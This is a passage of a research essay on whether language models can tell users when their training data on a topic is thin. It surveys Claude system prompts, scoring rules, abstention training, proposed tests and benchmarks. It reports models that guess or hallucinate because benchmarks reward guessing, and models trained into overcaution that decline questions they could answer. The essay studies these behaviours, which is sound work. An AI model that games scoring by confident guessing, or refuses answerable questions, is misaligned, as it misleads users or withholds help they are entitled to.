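A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer puts at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains versions of the prompts for its Claude apps from July 2024 to April 2026. The entry for Claude Opus 3, dated 12 July 2024, comes close to asking for a coverage warning. If a response contained a lot of precise information "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet", Claude was to end with a short reminder that it may hallucinate. It was to omit the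 reminder if the information was probably online many times, even if the subject was fairly obscure.

The condition is about coverage, but the reminder is about error. Users learned that the answer might be wrong and had to guess why.

The exception for widespread information fits the counting studies, in which the rarity of a fact predicted accuracy better than the rarity of its subject. The population of a tiny village may appear on dozens of websites that copy the same census table, while the name of its doctor in 1950 appears on one. Under the Opus 3 rule, only the doctor's name calls for a reminder, because it is the rarer fact.

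Two other prompts have the same date. The Claude Haiku 3 prompt had no reminder. The Claude Sonnet 3.5 prompt based the reminder on what the user asked, not on what Claude answered, and had no exception. It also treated "a very obscure person, object, or topic" as equivalent to rare information, while the Opus 3 prompt had kept the two separate. A separate line instructed Claude to warn that it might hallucinate citations whenever it mentioned a paper, article or book. The reminder and the citation warning both stayed in the Sonnet 3.5 prompt through its last revision in November 2024.

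Claude Haiku 3.5's October 2024 prompt included the same reminder but limited caveats to one sentence per response. Claude was also to avoid mentioning both its cutoff date and its possible mistakes in the same response. A second Haiku 3.5 prompt, for chats with images, is listed under the same date but must be later, because it mentions a model released in February 2025. In it, Claude was to answer questions about events very close to its training cutoff, such as the 2024 World Series, but let users know that it might have limited information. This is closer to a true coverage warning than the hallucination reminder is, because it concerns how much information Claude has.

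In February 2025 the prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7 extended the reminder to very recent events, releases and research, and to obscure topics in AI, including Anthropic's role in the field. It also told Claude to recommend that users double-check the information, without pointing them to a particular source. The prompt told Claude that it had no particular access to its training data, so Claude had to judge how often a fact appeared online from whatever sense of familiarity it had. Brzezinka's results suggest that this sense varies greatly between models.

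Three months later, the first prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, dated 22 May 2025, did not include the reminder. Neither did the two later revisions for Sonnet 4, the prompts that Anthropic had published for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 by October 2025, or those for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the first four months of 2026. Anthropic lists the changes but does not give reasons.

| Prompt | Date | When Claude should add a caution |
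|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3 | July 2024 | No instruction |
| Opus 3 | July 2024 | The answer holds precise information that is rare online |
| Sonnet 3.5 | July to November 2024 | The question asks for such information, or the answer cites a work |
| Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | The question asks for rare or very recent information |
| Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | The question concerns events after the cutoff, or facts that may have changed |
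| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | February and April 2026 | As above, or Claude isn't "absolutely certain" |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | As above, or Claude can't verify a figure, name or fact |
| Opus 5 | November 2026 | The question concerns events after the cutoff, or Claude isn't certain |

### Cutoff dates and short caveats

The cutoff date is the only kind of thin coverage that every recent prompt still addresses. It is also the easiest to handle, because Anthropic puts both the cutoff and the current date in the prompt, so Claude only has to compare them with the date of the event.

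The instructions for what Claude should do with the comparison have changed several times. A September 2024 revision for Sonnet 3.5 instructed it never to call later events unverified or rumours. The Sonnet 4.5 prompt instructed it to search the web for them without asking permission, so it would try to find the missing information instead of warning the user. The Opus 4.7 prompt, written for chats where search may be off, instructed it to give its latest information, state that this may be outdated, and suggest web search.

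The February 2026 prompt for Opus 4.6 included an instruction for Claude to say when it wasn't "absolutely certain" that what it recalled was true and relevant. The January prompt for Opus 4.5 had no such line. The instruction is about confidence, so it covers half-remembered facts about famous subjects as well as obscure ones.

Anthropic goes further in its prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. It gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of June 2026 and tells Claude to point out any web address, figure, name or fact that it can't verify. If Claude has no real basis for one, it should admit that it doesn't know "rather than guessing". Anthropic also tells Claude to keep caveats brief and devote most of the response to the main answer. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared this prompt with the one for Fable 5 and found that the line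 on brief caveats was new to that family of models, though Opus 4.7 already had a similar one.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian version of the Opus 5 page, includes a prompt dated 9 November 2026. In it, Anthropic gives the cutoff as the end of May 2026 and asks Claude to mention when it isn't certain and to keep caveats brief. The prompt doesn't contain Fable 5.1's lines about verification and guessing. A stricter rule for children's over-the-counter medicine forbids Claude to give a dose from memory when it can't find the product's label, however much it has read about the medicine.

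Taken literally, these instructions would make Claude add a caution to nearly every factual answer, because few facts are absolutely certain and Claude can't verify a name or figure it recalls without web search. The request for brevity favours fewer cautions, and no prompt sets a probability below which Claude should add one. How often users see a caution therefore depends on judgement the model acquired in training.

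The published text is also incomplete. According to *System prompts*, the index page for Anthropic's current collection, the company publishes one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search off, and uses unpublished versions in other chats. Willison describes further unpublished blocks for particular tools and features. The old reminder could still be in one of these. Developers who use Claude through its API don't get the app's prompts, so they would have to write their own.

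The prompts also don't come with any measurement of how often Claude obeyed the reminder, or how often the information was actually rare when it did. There is some reason to doubt that such instructions work well, since DeepSeek-V3 made up birthdays for Adam Kalai even when told to answer only if it knew. An instruction can't help much if training has taught the model to guess.

### When guessing pays

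Training and testing both work by scoring answers, and the scores determine whether a guess is worthwhile. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below.

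| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The first row shows the usual way to grade an AI benchmark. Without a penalty for wrong answers, any guess that could be right scores better on average than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

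Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations survive later training. They imagine two models with the same knowledge. Model A correctly signals when it is uncertain and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. Suppose both can answer 600 of 1,000 questions without guessing, and one in ten of B's guesses on the rest is right. B then scores 640 and A scores 600, so a developer choosing by score will pick B. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, B would score 280.

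The two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA are a real example of this comparison. o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of about 0.04 points per error would make their scores equal. With a penalty of one point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, which is still slightly worse than abstaining on every question.

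Researchers have built many separate tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think a few of these can't outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing. They quote an observation from the 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored and stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust how willing it is to guess.

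The arithmetic is sound, but how strongly benchmarks steer developers is an empirical question. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although its accuracy on SimpleQA was two points lower than o4-mini's, so a company can accept a slightly lower score. Developers also choose their own training rewards, which need not match the public benchmarks and which directly affect how often a model refuses to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, could cut refusals by more than 80 percent. When unanswerable maths problems made up a tenth of the training data, the models largely recovered the ability to refuse, with little loss on solvable problems.

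Even perfect scoring of this kind wouldn't teach a model to give a coverage warning. If a model answers and adds that its training data was thin, the grader marks the answer and ignores the warning. A stricter grader might count the warning as an abstention, and then the model would lose a point for adding one to a correct answer.

### Teaching "I don't know"

The earlier training methods rely on examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model questions with known answers. They then turned each question into a training example containing the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. After training on these examples, the model could add the same remarks to new answers, including on tasks outside the training set.

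Like a coverage warning, this gives the user an answer with a remark attached. But the remark is based on whether the model's past answers were right or wrong, so it expresses confidence. If the model had calculated 48,317 + 26,955 correctly, the example would read "I am sure", however rare the sum is in the training data.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, 2024) trained models to decline questions instead of giving a warning. They had a model answer each trivia question ten times and counted the question as known if the number of right answers met a set cutoff. For the other questions, they used a refusal as the training answer. The trained model declined most questions it couldn't answer, but it also declined some that it could. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced this overcaution.

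The cutoff has the same effect as t in the scoring formula. If all ten answers must be right, a question that the model gets right nine times in ten is treated as one it can't answer, and training teaches the model to withhold an answer that was probably correct. A strict cutoff is also a poor measure of coverage, because Pythia's training text contained the answers to most of the questions that failed such a test.

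A different approach changes the model's vocabulary. In *I Don't Know* (2024), Cohen, Dobler and colleagues added a special token that stands for "I don't know" and continued a model's pretraining with a modified target. Ordinary pretraining puts all of the target probability on the token that really comes next. The new method moves a share λ of it to the special token:

λ = 0.5 × (1 − probability of the right token ÷ probability of the model's top choice)

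If the model gives the right token 20 percent and some wrong token 40 percent, λ is 0.25, so the target is 75 percent for the right token and 25 percent for "I don't know". If the right token is already the model's top choice, λ is zero. The trained models expressed uncertainty in many places where they had previously made mistakes, but lost a small part of their earlier knowledge.

This method uses every position in ordinary text, so it needs no question set. The label still depends on whether the model predicted correctly, so an unpredictable word in a novel can raise λ as much as a missing fact, even though no amount of extra text would make the word predictable.

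Training on examples has another risk when the examples contain facts the model doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. *R-Tuning* supplies correct answers even to questions the model got wrong, so its examples contain new facts.

### Rewarding abstention and honest confidence

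Reinforcement learning can make abstaining score better than answering whenever the model is likely to be wrong, so it doesn't need a fixed list of questions to refuse. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring formula with t at 0.5.

The model attempts each question several times, and training favours attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose it gives three wrong answers and abstains once. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, all four attempts score the same and the model learns nothing. With the three-level reward, the average is −0.75. Abstaining scores 0.75 above that and each wrong answer 0.25 below, so training makes abstaining more likely.

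If a later group contains one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, the average reward is −0.25. The right answer gains most, the abstention gains a little and the wrong answers lose. *TruthRL* reports 28.9 percent fewer hallucinations across four sets of questions than reinforcement learning with a two-level reward.

A model that abstains when its confidence is low withholds some correct answers, even if its confidence perfectly matches its chance of being right. Suppose that chance is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across a set of questions. The table shows what users get from every 100 questions if the model abstains below each confidence threshold.

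| Threshold t | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 75 |

At a threshold of 0.5, users lose a quarter of the right answers but avoid three quarters of the wrong ones. At 0.75, they lose more than half of the right answers. A warning prevents this loss because users still see the answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) reward honest confidence instead, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model reasons about a question, answers it and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

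c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. At p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.2 points with a stated confidence of 100 percent and 0.36 with 60 percent. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which increases with p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also maximizes the reward.

Some other rules that reward honest confidence lack this second property. If the reward used the logarithm of the stated probability instead of the squared error, a model with a 50 percent chance of being right would average about −0.19 points for an honest answer. It could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The squared penalty removes that incentive because it can't exceed 1 point.

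On questions that require combining facts from two articles, the method produced an average gap of 0.03 between stated confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, with almost no change in accuracy. The researchers supplied eight paragraphs with each question and often left out one or both of the relevant ones. The result is therefore limited evidence about thin training data, because the model learned to lower its confidence when evidence was missing from its prompt.

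*R-Tuning*, *TruthRL* and *Beyond Binary Rewards* all compare an answer with an answer key. Song and colleagues label a problem by whether anyone could solve it. None of these labels records how much training text covered the subject, so a model could match all of them and still be unable to tell users accurately when a correct answer falls where its training data is thin.

### Building coverage labels from an open corpus

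A developer could create the missing labels with a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo or Pythia.

1. Collect factual questions with known answers, together with every common name for each subject and answer.
2. Count the training documents that mention both. Check a sample to see how many state the fact.
3. Label a question "thin" if fewer than, say, five documents state the fact and "dense" if more than a hundred do. Leave out the questions in between.
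4. Have the model answer every question, and choose equal numbers of right and wrong answers within each group.
5. Train the model to follow its answer with a specific warning, such as "little of my training text dealt with this league", for thin questions only.

The fourth step separates coverage from confidence. Suppose the model gets 80 percent of the thin questions wrong and 20 percent of the dense ones. If it warned whenever its answer was wrong, it would match the coverage label 80 percent of the time without having learned anything about coverage. Once each group is half right and half wrong, the same behaviour matches the label only 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

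In the fifth step, the developer should keep the model's own answer, even if it is wrong, and train only on the words after it. Supplying the correct answer would teach the model new facts, with the risk that Gekhman's experiment found. Training on the whole response would reinforce the wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning could use the same labels. The model would gain 1 point for warning when coverage is thin, lose t/(1 − t) points for warning when it is dense, and score 0 for staying silent. By the same arithmetic as before, it should warn only when the probability that coverage is thin exceeds t. The reward would have to ignore whether the answer was right, or the model could again learn to use its confidence in place of coverage. Setting t too low could also teach it to warn about almost everything.

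Researchers have already done parts of this. Kusuma and colleagues' search of Pythia's training text was a basic form of the labelling step, though errors by their AI judge would carry over into the labels. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* trained a predictor on real counts, but as a tool separate from the model. *R-Tuning* and the reinforcement learning methods teach a model to produce the message, but with labels based on correctness rather than coverage. Combining this training with coverage labels would directly test whether a model can learn to warn about thin coverage.

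Training a model with labels to give the warning might fail because the model lacks the information. Labels can teach a model to report something that its activations already contain, but Brzezinka's familiarity score barely tracked popularity in the Qwen and Gemma models. The labels would also be hard to define for much of what people ask. A question about a birthday has one subject and one answer to count in the training data, but a request to review a contract or plan a week of meals has no obvious pair of names to look up.

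A developer that has a coverage score from another source could put it in the prompt, as Anthropic does with the cutoff date. For example, the developer could search the training text before the model answers each request and add a line such as "documents on this subject: 4". The model would then have to phrase the warning but not estimate the number, so it wouldn't need a reliable internal signal. The developer would have to run the searches and maintain the index.

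## Checking that the warning is true

Anyone with an answer key can check whether a model's confidence is well calibrated, but checking a warning about thin training data requires access to that data, which most developers don't release. If a chatbot correctly names the winner of a minor Finnish league and adds that its training data contained little about the league, the correct answer neither supports nor refutes the warning.

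According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), modern training corpora are so large that even developers with full access find it hard to estimate how often any one fact appears. Several checks are still possible, but those that need less access provide weaker evidence.

### Comparing warnings with an open corpus

The most direct check uses a model whose training text is public. Researchers would ask it several thousand questions, count the training documents relevant to each one, and see whether the warnings appear on the questions with few documents. *LMEnt* (2025) would save them some of the counting because it provides a 3.6-billion-token training corpus with labels for about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million people, places and other things.

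Ordinary text searches can return counts that are too low. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, points out that an exact search undercounts because a curly quotation mark or a moved line break prevents a match. A search service that is down also returns nothing, which looks like a count of zero. Nik Khah therefore began every batch of searches with the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was certain to be in the searched text.

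Warnings could match the counts even if the model has no information about its own training. Famous subjects are common in every large corpus, so a model could produce accurate warnings by estimating how famous a subject is. One control is to have a separate program predict the counts from the questions alone. The model's warnings should match the counts more closely than that program's predictions do.

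A stricter control uses two models with different training text. Nik Khah took 747 sentences from six novels and counted their copies in the training data of OLMo-2 and Pythia. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo-2's data and ten times in Pythia's. If exposure matters, the model trained on more copies of a sentence should predict it more easily. The results showed this effect, but it was very small, with a within-novel rank correlation of −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter models. Researchers could test warnings the same way, using facts that are common in one corpus and rare in the other. Each model should warn more often about the facts that are rare in its own training data.

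It would be hard to show that such a warning is true. Sentences from the training text of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model were only slightly easier for it to predict than unseen ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, and the figure didn't rise as the number of copies in that text went from one to 999. The AUROC reached 0.83 for famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but the effect of repetition can't be separated from the effect of fame. Repetition may have a clearer effect on knowledge of facts, since Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the number of documents containing a fact.

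Passing this test would show that the warnings track real counts for real questions in one open model. The result might not hold for Claude and Gemini, which have different data and different later training. Using an open corpus as a stand-in for their data is also risky. Counts for facts agreed closely across Kandpal's corpora, but Nik Khah's two sets of sentence counts had a rank correlation of only 0.15.

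### Planting facts

Researchers who can train a model can separate the effect of frequency from other differences between rare and common facts by inventing facts and choosing how often each one appears in the training data. One invented fact in *The Future of Facts* is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The model trains on several paraphrases of each fact, and the test questions use formats that never appeared in training.

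In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted mostly real documents into a full-scale training run. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. They compared the result with the model the Allen Institute had already released, which was trained on the same data without the insertions.

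A single exposure made a document slightly more predictable on average, but usually not enough to show that it had been in the training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents, comparing the two models identified between 4 and 9 percent of the inserted ones, depending on the method. Most papers inserted several times became detectable between four and eight exposures. Methods that used only the trained model performed close to chance on documents included once. A chatbot has no second model for comparison, so it probably can't distinguish one mention from none.

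The model also got better at predicting scientific papers left out of its training data, because it had trained on similar papers. This improvement was larger than the extra improvement from adding a particular paper. A planted-facts test therefore needs some invented subjects that never appear in the training data, to measure how much familiarity spreads from the subjects that do.

A larger version of the experiment proposed earlier, with invented towns instead of people, could test the warnings themselves:

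1. Invent 1,200 towns and divide them by lot into six groups of 200. Write 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 short documents about each town, depending on its group, and give its founding year in every one. At 150 tokens each, the 68,200 documents come to about 10 million tokens, or 0.02 percent of a 50-billion-token training stage.
2. For half of the towns with 256 documents, give one year in half of the documents and a different year in the rest.
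3. Spread the documents evenly through the training. In Banaei and colleagues' run, documents from the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect.
4. Teach the model to give coverage warnings using real subjects only, so that it never sees a label for an invented town.
5. Ask two questions about each town. One asks when the town was founded. The other supplies a year and asks for arithmetic: if the town was founded in 1871, how old was it in 1950?

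With the same cutoffs as before, fewer than five documents for thin and more than a hundred for dense, a warning that follows coverage and one that follows confidence should come apart:

| Documents about the town | Question | Warning based on coverage | Warning based on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Founding year | Yes | Yes |
| 0 or 1 | Arithmetic | Yes | No |
| 256, all agreeing | Founding year | No | No |
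| 256, in conflict | Founding year | No | Yes |

Towns with four documents should also get the warning, and it should become less frequent at 16 and 64 documents. With 200 towns in each group, the measured warning rate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points, and the test would detect a true difference of 14 points between two groups about four times in five. The researchers should set the pass mark in advance. For example, a model might pass if it gives warnings for at least 80 percent of the thinly covered towns and at most 20 percent of the densely covered ones, and if the rates for the two questions differ by no more than 10 points.

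A very capable model might notice that the documents look synthetic and distrust them, a possibility that *Believe It or Not* (2025) raises about implanted facts. It would then also warn about towns with 256 documents, and so fail the check.

A pass would be strong evidence that frequency itself causes the warnings, because the common towns were chosen at random. It wouldn't show how well the warnings work for real subjects, which have several names and overlap with other topics. Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model, but its developer could run it and publish the results.

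### Invented names and events after the cutoff

A tester who can't see the training text can still ask about things it can't have covered. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 such things by recombining parts of real names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no exact match in a public corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, then tested 23 models and counted every response except an abstention as a hallucination.

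The wording of the question made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 6 percent of invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained 42 percent of them when asked what they meant. Gemma 3 12B placed an invented "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York. Users mostly ask questions that assume the subject exists, so a warning has to work on those.

Jung and Gonen also compared invented names with real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate on invented names correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare real names and at 0.31 with the rate on common ones. This suggests that a model's behaviour on invented names gives some indication of its behaviour where coverage is thin. But the rates are for whole sets of questions, so the correlation doesn't establish that a model can pick out the rare names within a set.

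A model that warned about everything would pass a test made up only of invented names, so testers need to include common real names too. Some of the models that abstained most on invented names also abstained more often than other models on real ones. Odd spelling can reveal that a name is invented, as Brzezinka found with Polish names. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that when a corpus is closed, nobody can guarantee that an invented name is absent from it.

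The most serious weakness of testing the warning with invented things is that they are missing from the training data and questions about them also have no right answer. A model that warned whenever its confidence was low would therefore do just as well on the test as one that tracked how much training data it had on a subject.

Questions about events after the training cutoff share this weakness. A model can also pass just by comparing dates if its prompt contains the cutoff and the current date, as Anthropic's prompts for the Claude apps do. Testers should use the API, where those prompts don't apply, and leave both dates out of their own prompts. They should also include events from the last months before the cutoff, which the training text covers only thinly.

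### Asking again

The easiest check is to ask the same question many times in different wordings. The amount of training text on a subject is fixed once training ends, so a warning that appears for some wordings but not others must be wrong some of the time. This check can't show that a consistent warning is true, because it could be wrong every time.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It found many reliable answers, a handful of clear inconsistencies, and some outdated information that chatbots presented as current. A similar test of warnings should use a fixed version of a model, because a developer might change the model or its prompt within ten weeks.

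*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) automates the questioning. Its program keeps generating new questions and measures the entropy of the answers, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. On three existing sets of questions, entropy separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an average accuracy of 67 to 70 percent. The models were small and old, and entropy is another measure of confidence.

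Testers should also vary the answer options in the prompt. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers gave models logic problems with "Unknown" as an extra option, then replaced it with random words such as "Triangular". The models chose the random word almost as often as "Unknown". A model might likewise add a coverage warning because the prompt offers one. Testers could check this by replacing the offered warning with an irrelevant sentence.

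A tester can separate coverage from confidence without access to the training data. The tester asks the model a question, how confident it is in its answer, and how much of its training text dealt with the subject, then pastes in a document that answers the question and asks again. The model's confidence should rise, but its estimate of coverage should hardly move, because its training hasn't changed. If both rise, the model probably isn't estimating coverage.

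### Testimony or inference

A person who says "I never studied Finnish basketball" is giving testimony about their own experience. A stranger might infer the same thing from how few people study it. A model's statement that it saw little text on the subject could be testimony or inference.

The later of Anthropic's two prompts for Claude Haiku 3.5 implies inference. It tells Claude that it has no "particular access to the methods or data used to train it", and that it knows only what the prompt and public sources say about it. A model doesn't keep a list of its training documents. Training on them changed its weights, which may leave some signal of familiarity, and the question is whether the model can report that signal. (A model that gives the cutoff date from its prompt is doing neither. It is passing on what the developer wrote.)

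*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes the usual standard, which is privileged access. People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from outward signs. The paper discusses an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. A different model did equally well from the same text, so the first model didn't need inside information.

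Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer particular questions. When one model said yes and another said no, the one that said yes was barely more likely to do better, and this advantage disappeared once Moran and Whiting accounted for differences in overall accuracy. Claude's self-assessments matched Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own. On factual questions, the models seemed to share a general idea of which questions are hard. The models assessed themselves only with yes or no, so the method could miss finer self-knowledge.

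In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined two kinds of evidence that models can report their internal states. In the first kind, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, and when the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the most common label. In the second kind, models reported whether someone had tampered with their activations. Four open models often reported tampering when the researchers had only given them a strange prompt.

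Other evidence suggests that models have some access to their own internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and the model's reports changed accordingly. Instead of relying on self-reports, Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could strategically use their own confidence. Frontier models released since early 2024 showed a growing ability to do so, though it was coarse and depended on the context. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed.

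None of these experiments asked models how much training text they had seen on a subject. Until one does, it seems safest to treat a model's statements about its training coverage as inference. They can still be useful. A model can estimate how much people have written about Finnish women's basketball, and since most developers train on much of the same web, that estimate will often be about right for its own training data. It will be wrong where a developer's data is unusual. The PLLuM models could be used to test whether a model is only inferring its coverage. If its estimates for Polish subjects were the same before and after its extra Polish training, it would be guessing from how well known the subjects are.

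A model trained to report a familiarity signal might still give reports that don't depend on the signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models trained in the ordinary way to report an internal signal learned a shortcut that bypassed it. Intervening on the signal during training fixed this. A developer that has trained a model to warn users about thin training data should therefore alter the familiarity signal directly and see whether the warnings change.

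### Scores on abstention benchmarks

The closest published results come from tests of whether models decline questions they would get wrong. The most current is AA-Omniscience, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models were told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, in instructions that *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October, dropping questions that had become too easy and adding new ones.

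The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it matches the earlier scoring formula with t at 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of questions without a right answer on which the model gave a wrong one instead of declining or answering in part. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published figures for two of these models are enough to work out what happened on every 100 questions:

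| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly answered | 37 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

(The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 knew more, but when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero. The questions have become harder since then, so models have improved more than their scores have.

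A model's general ability is a poor guide to these results. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 405B did better than several models that were stronger overall. A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it declines too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

These benchmarks grade answers against a key and don't record how much training text covered each question. Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 could have had equally thin data on the questions they missed and differed only in how readily they guessed. A model can also improve its score by being less confident about questions that look difficult, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that this doesn't require self-knowledge. *Know2Guess* (2026), which tested nine open models, similarly cautions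 that a high abstention rate on its unanswerable questions doesn't prove that a model knows what it knows.

Other benchmarks have less to do with how well training data covers a topic. AbstentionBench covers six reasons why a question might have no answer. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), thirteen of its parts consist of questions that leave out a necessary premise, which more training text wouldn't supply.

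Researchers could turn a benchmark like AA-Omniscience into a test of coverage by running it on an open model, recording a document count for each question, and scoring warnings and answers separately.

### What disclosure would have to include

Rules that make developers disclose their training data, such as those in the EU and California, could help outsiders check coverage warnings. How much they help depends on how much detail they require.

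A list of datasets would let an outsider check whether the developer included a particular source, such as an archive of Finnish sports news. It wouldn't show how many documents about women's basketball the archive held, or how many survived the developer's filtering. Totals for each language would be enough to check a general warning about Urdu, but not a warning about a village doctor.

Checking a warning about a single request requires a count of the training text that matches it. A developer could provide such counts without publishing the text by running a search service that returns only numbers. The public index that Nik Khah used already searches whole training corpora in about thirty milliseconds. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to index everything it trained on, unless it could prove this cryptographically. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proposes cryptographic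 proof for a different problem, the abuse of abstention.

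## Deciding when to warn and when to do something else

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests to a chatbot fall where its training data is thin. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the other 950 gives 45 true warnings and 95 false ones, so only 32 percent of its warnings are true. If the false alarm rate falls to 1 percent, the detector gives about 10 false warnings, and about 83 percent of its warnings are true.

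The share of warnings that are correct also depends on who is asking. On a site about minor sports leagues, perhaps 200 of every 1,000 requests would fall where the training data is thin, and 69 percent of the first detector's warnings would be correct. If only 10 of every 1,000 did, 8 percent of its warnings would be correct.

Some real detectors would do worse than either of these. At a threshold that flags 5 percent of familiar inputs, the Mahalanobis detector caught 10 percent of the older skin images. If 50 of every 1,000 requests fell where training data is thin, about one in ten warnings would be correct at that level of performance. With AP-OOD's performance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, just under half would be correct.

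### When a warning pays

A warning that is usually false can still be worth giving if checking is cheap and errors are expensive. Let e be the chance that a flagged answer is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of checking, and q the chance that a check finds the error. A warning pays when

e × q × L > c

or, put another way, when e is greater than c ÷ (q × L). The share of users who act on the warning drops out, because it scales the benefit and the cost equally. (That stops being true if false alarms teach users to ignore the warnings.)

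Suppose the chatbot wrongly answers 60 percent of the requests where its training data is thin and 5 percent of the rest. Checking an answer takes two minutes and always finds any error, and users check every answer that comes with a warning and no others. The table shows the total minutes lost over 1,000 requests.

| Cost of a missed error | Never warn | Warn, 10% false alarms | Warn, 1% false alarms | Check every answer |
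|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 388 | 509 | 359 | 2,000 |
| 20 minutes | 1,550 | 1,195 | 1,110 | 2,000 |
| 100 minutes | 7,750 | 4,855 | 5,112 | 2,000 |

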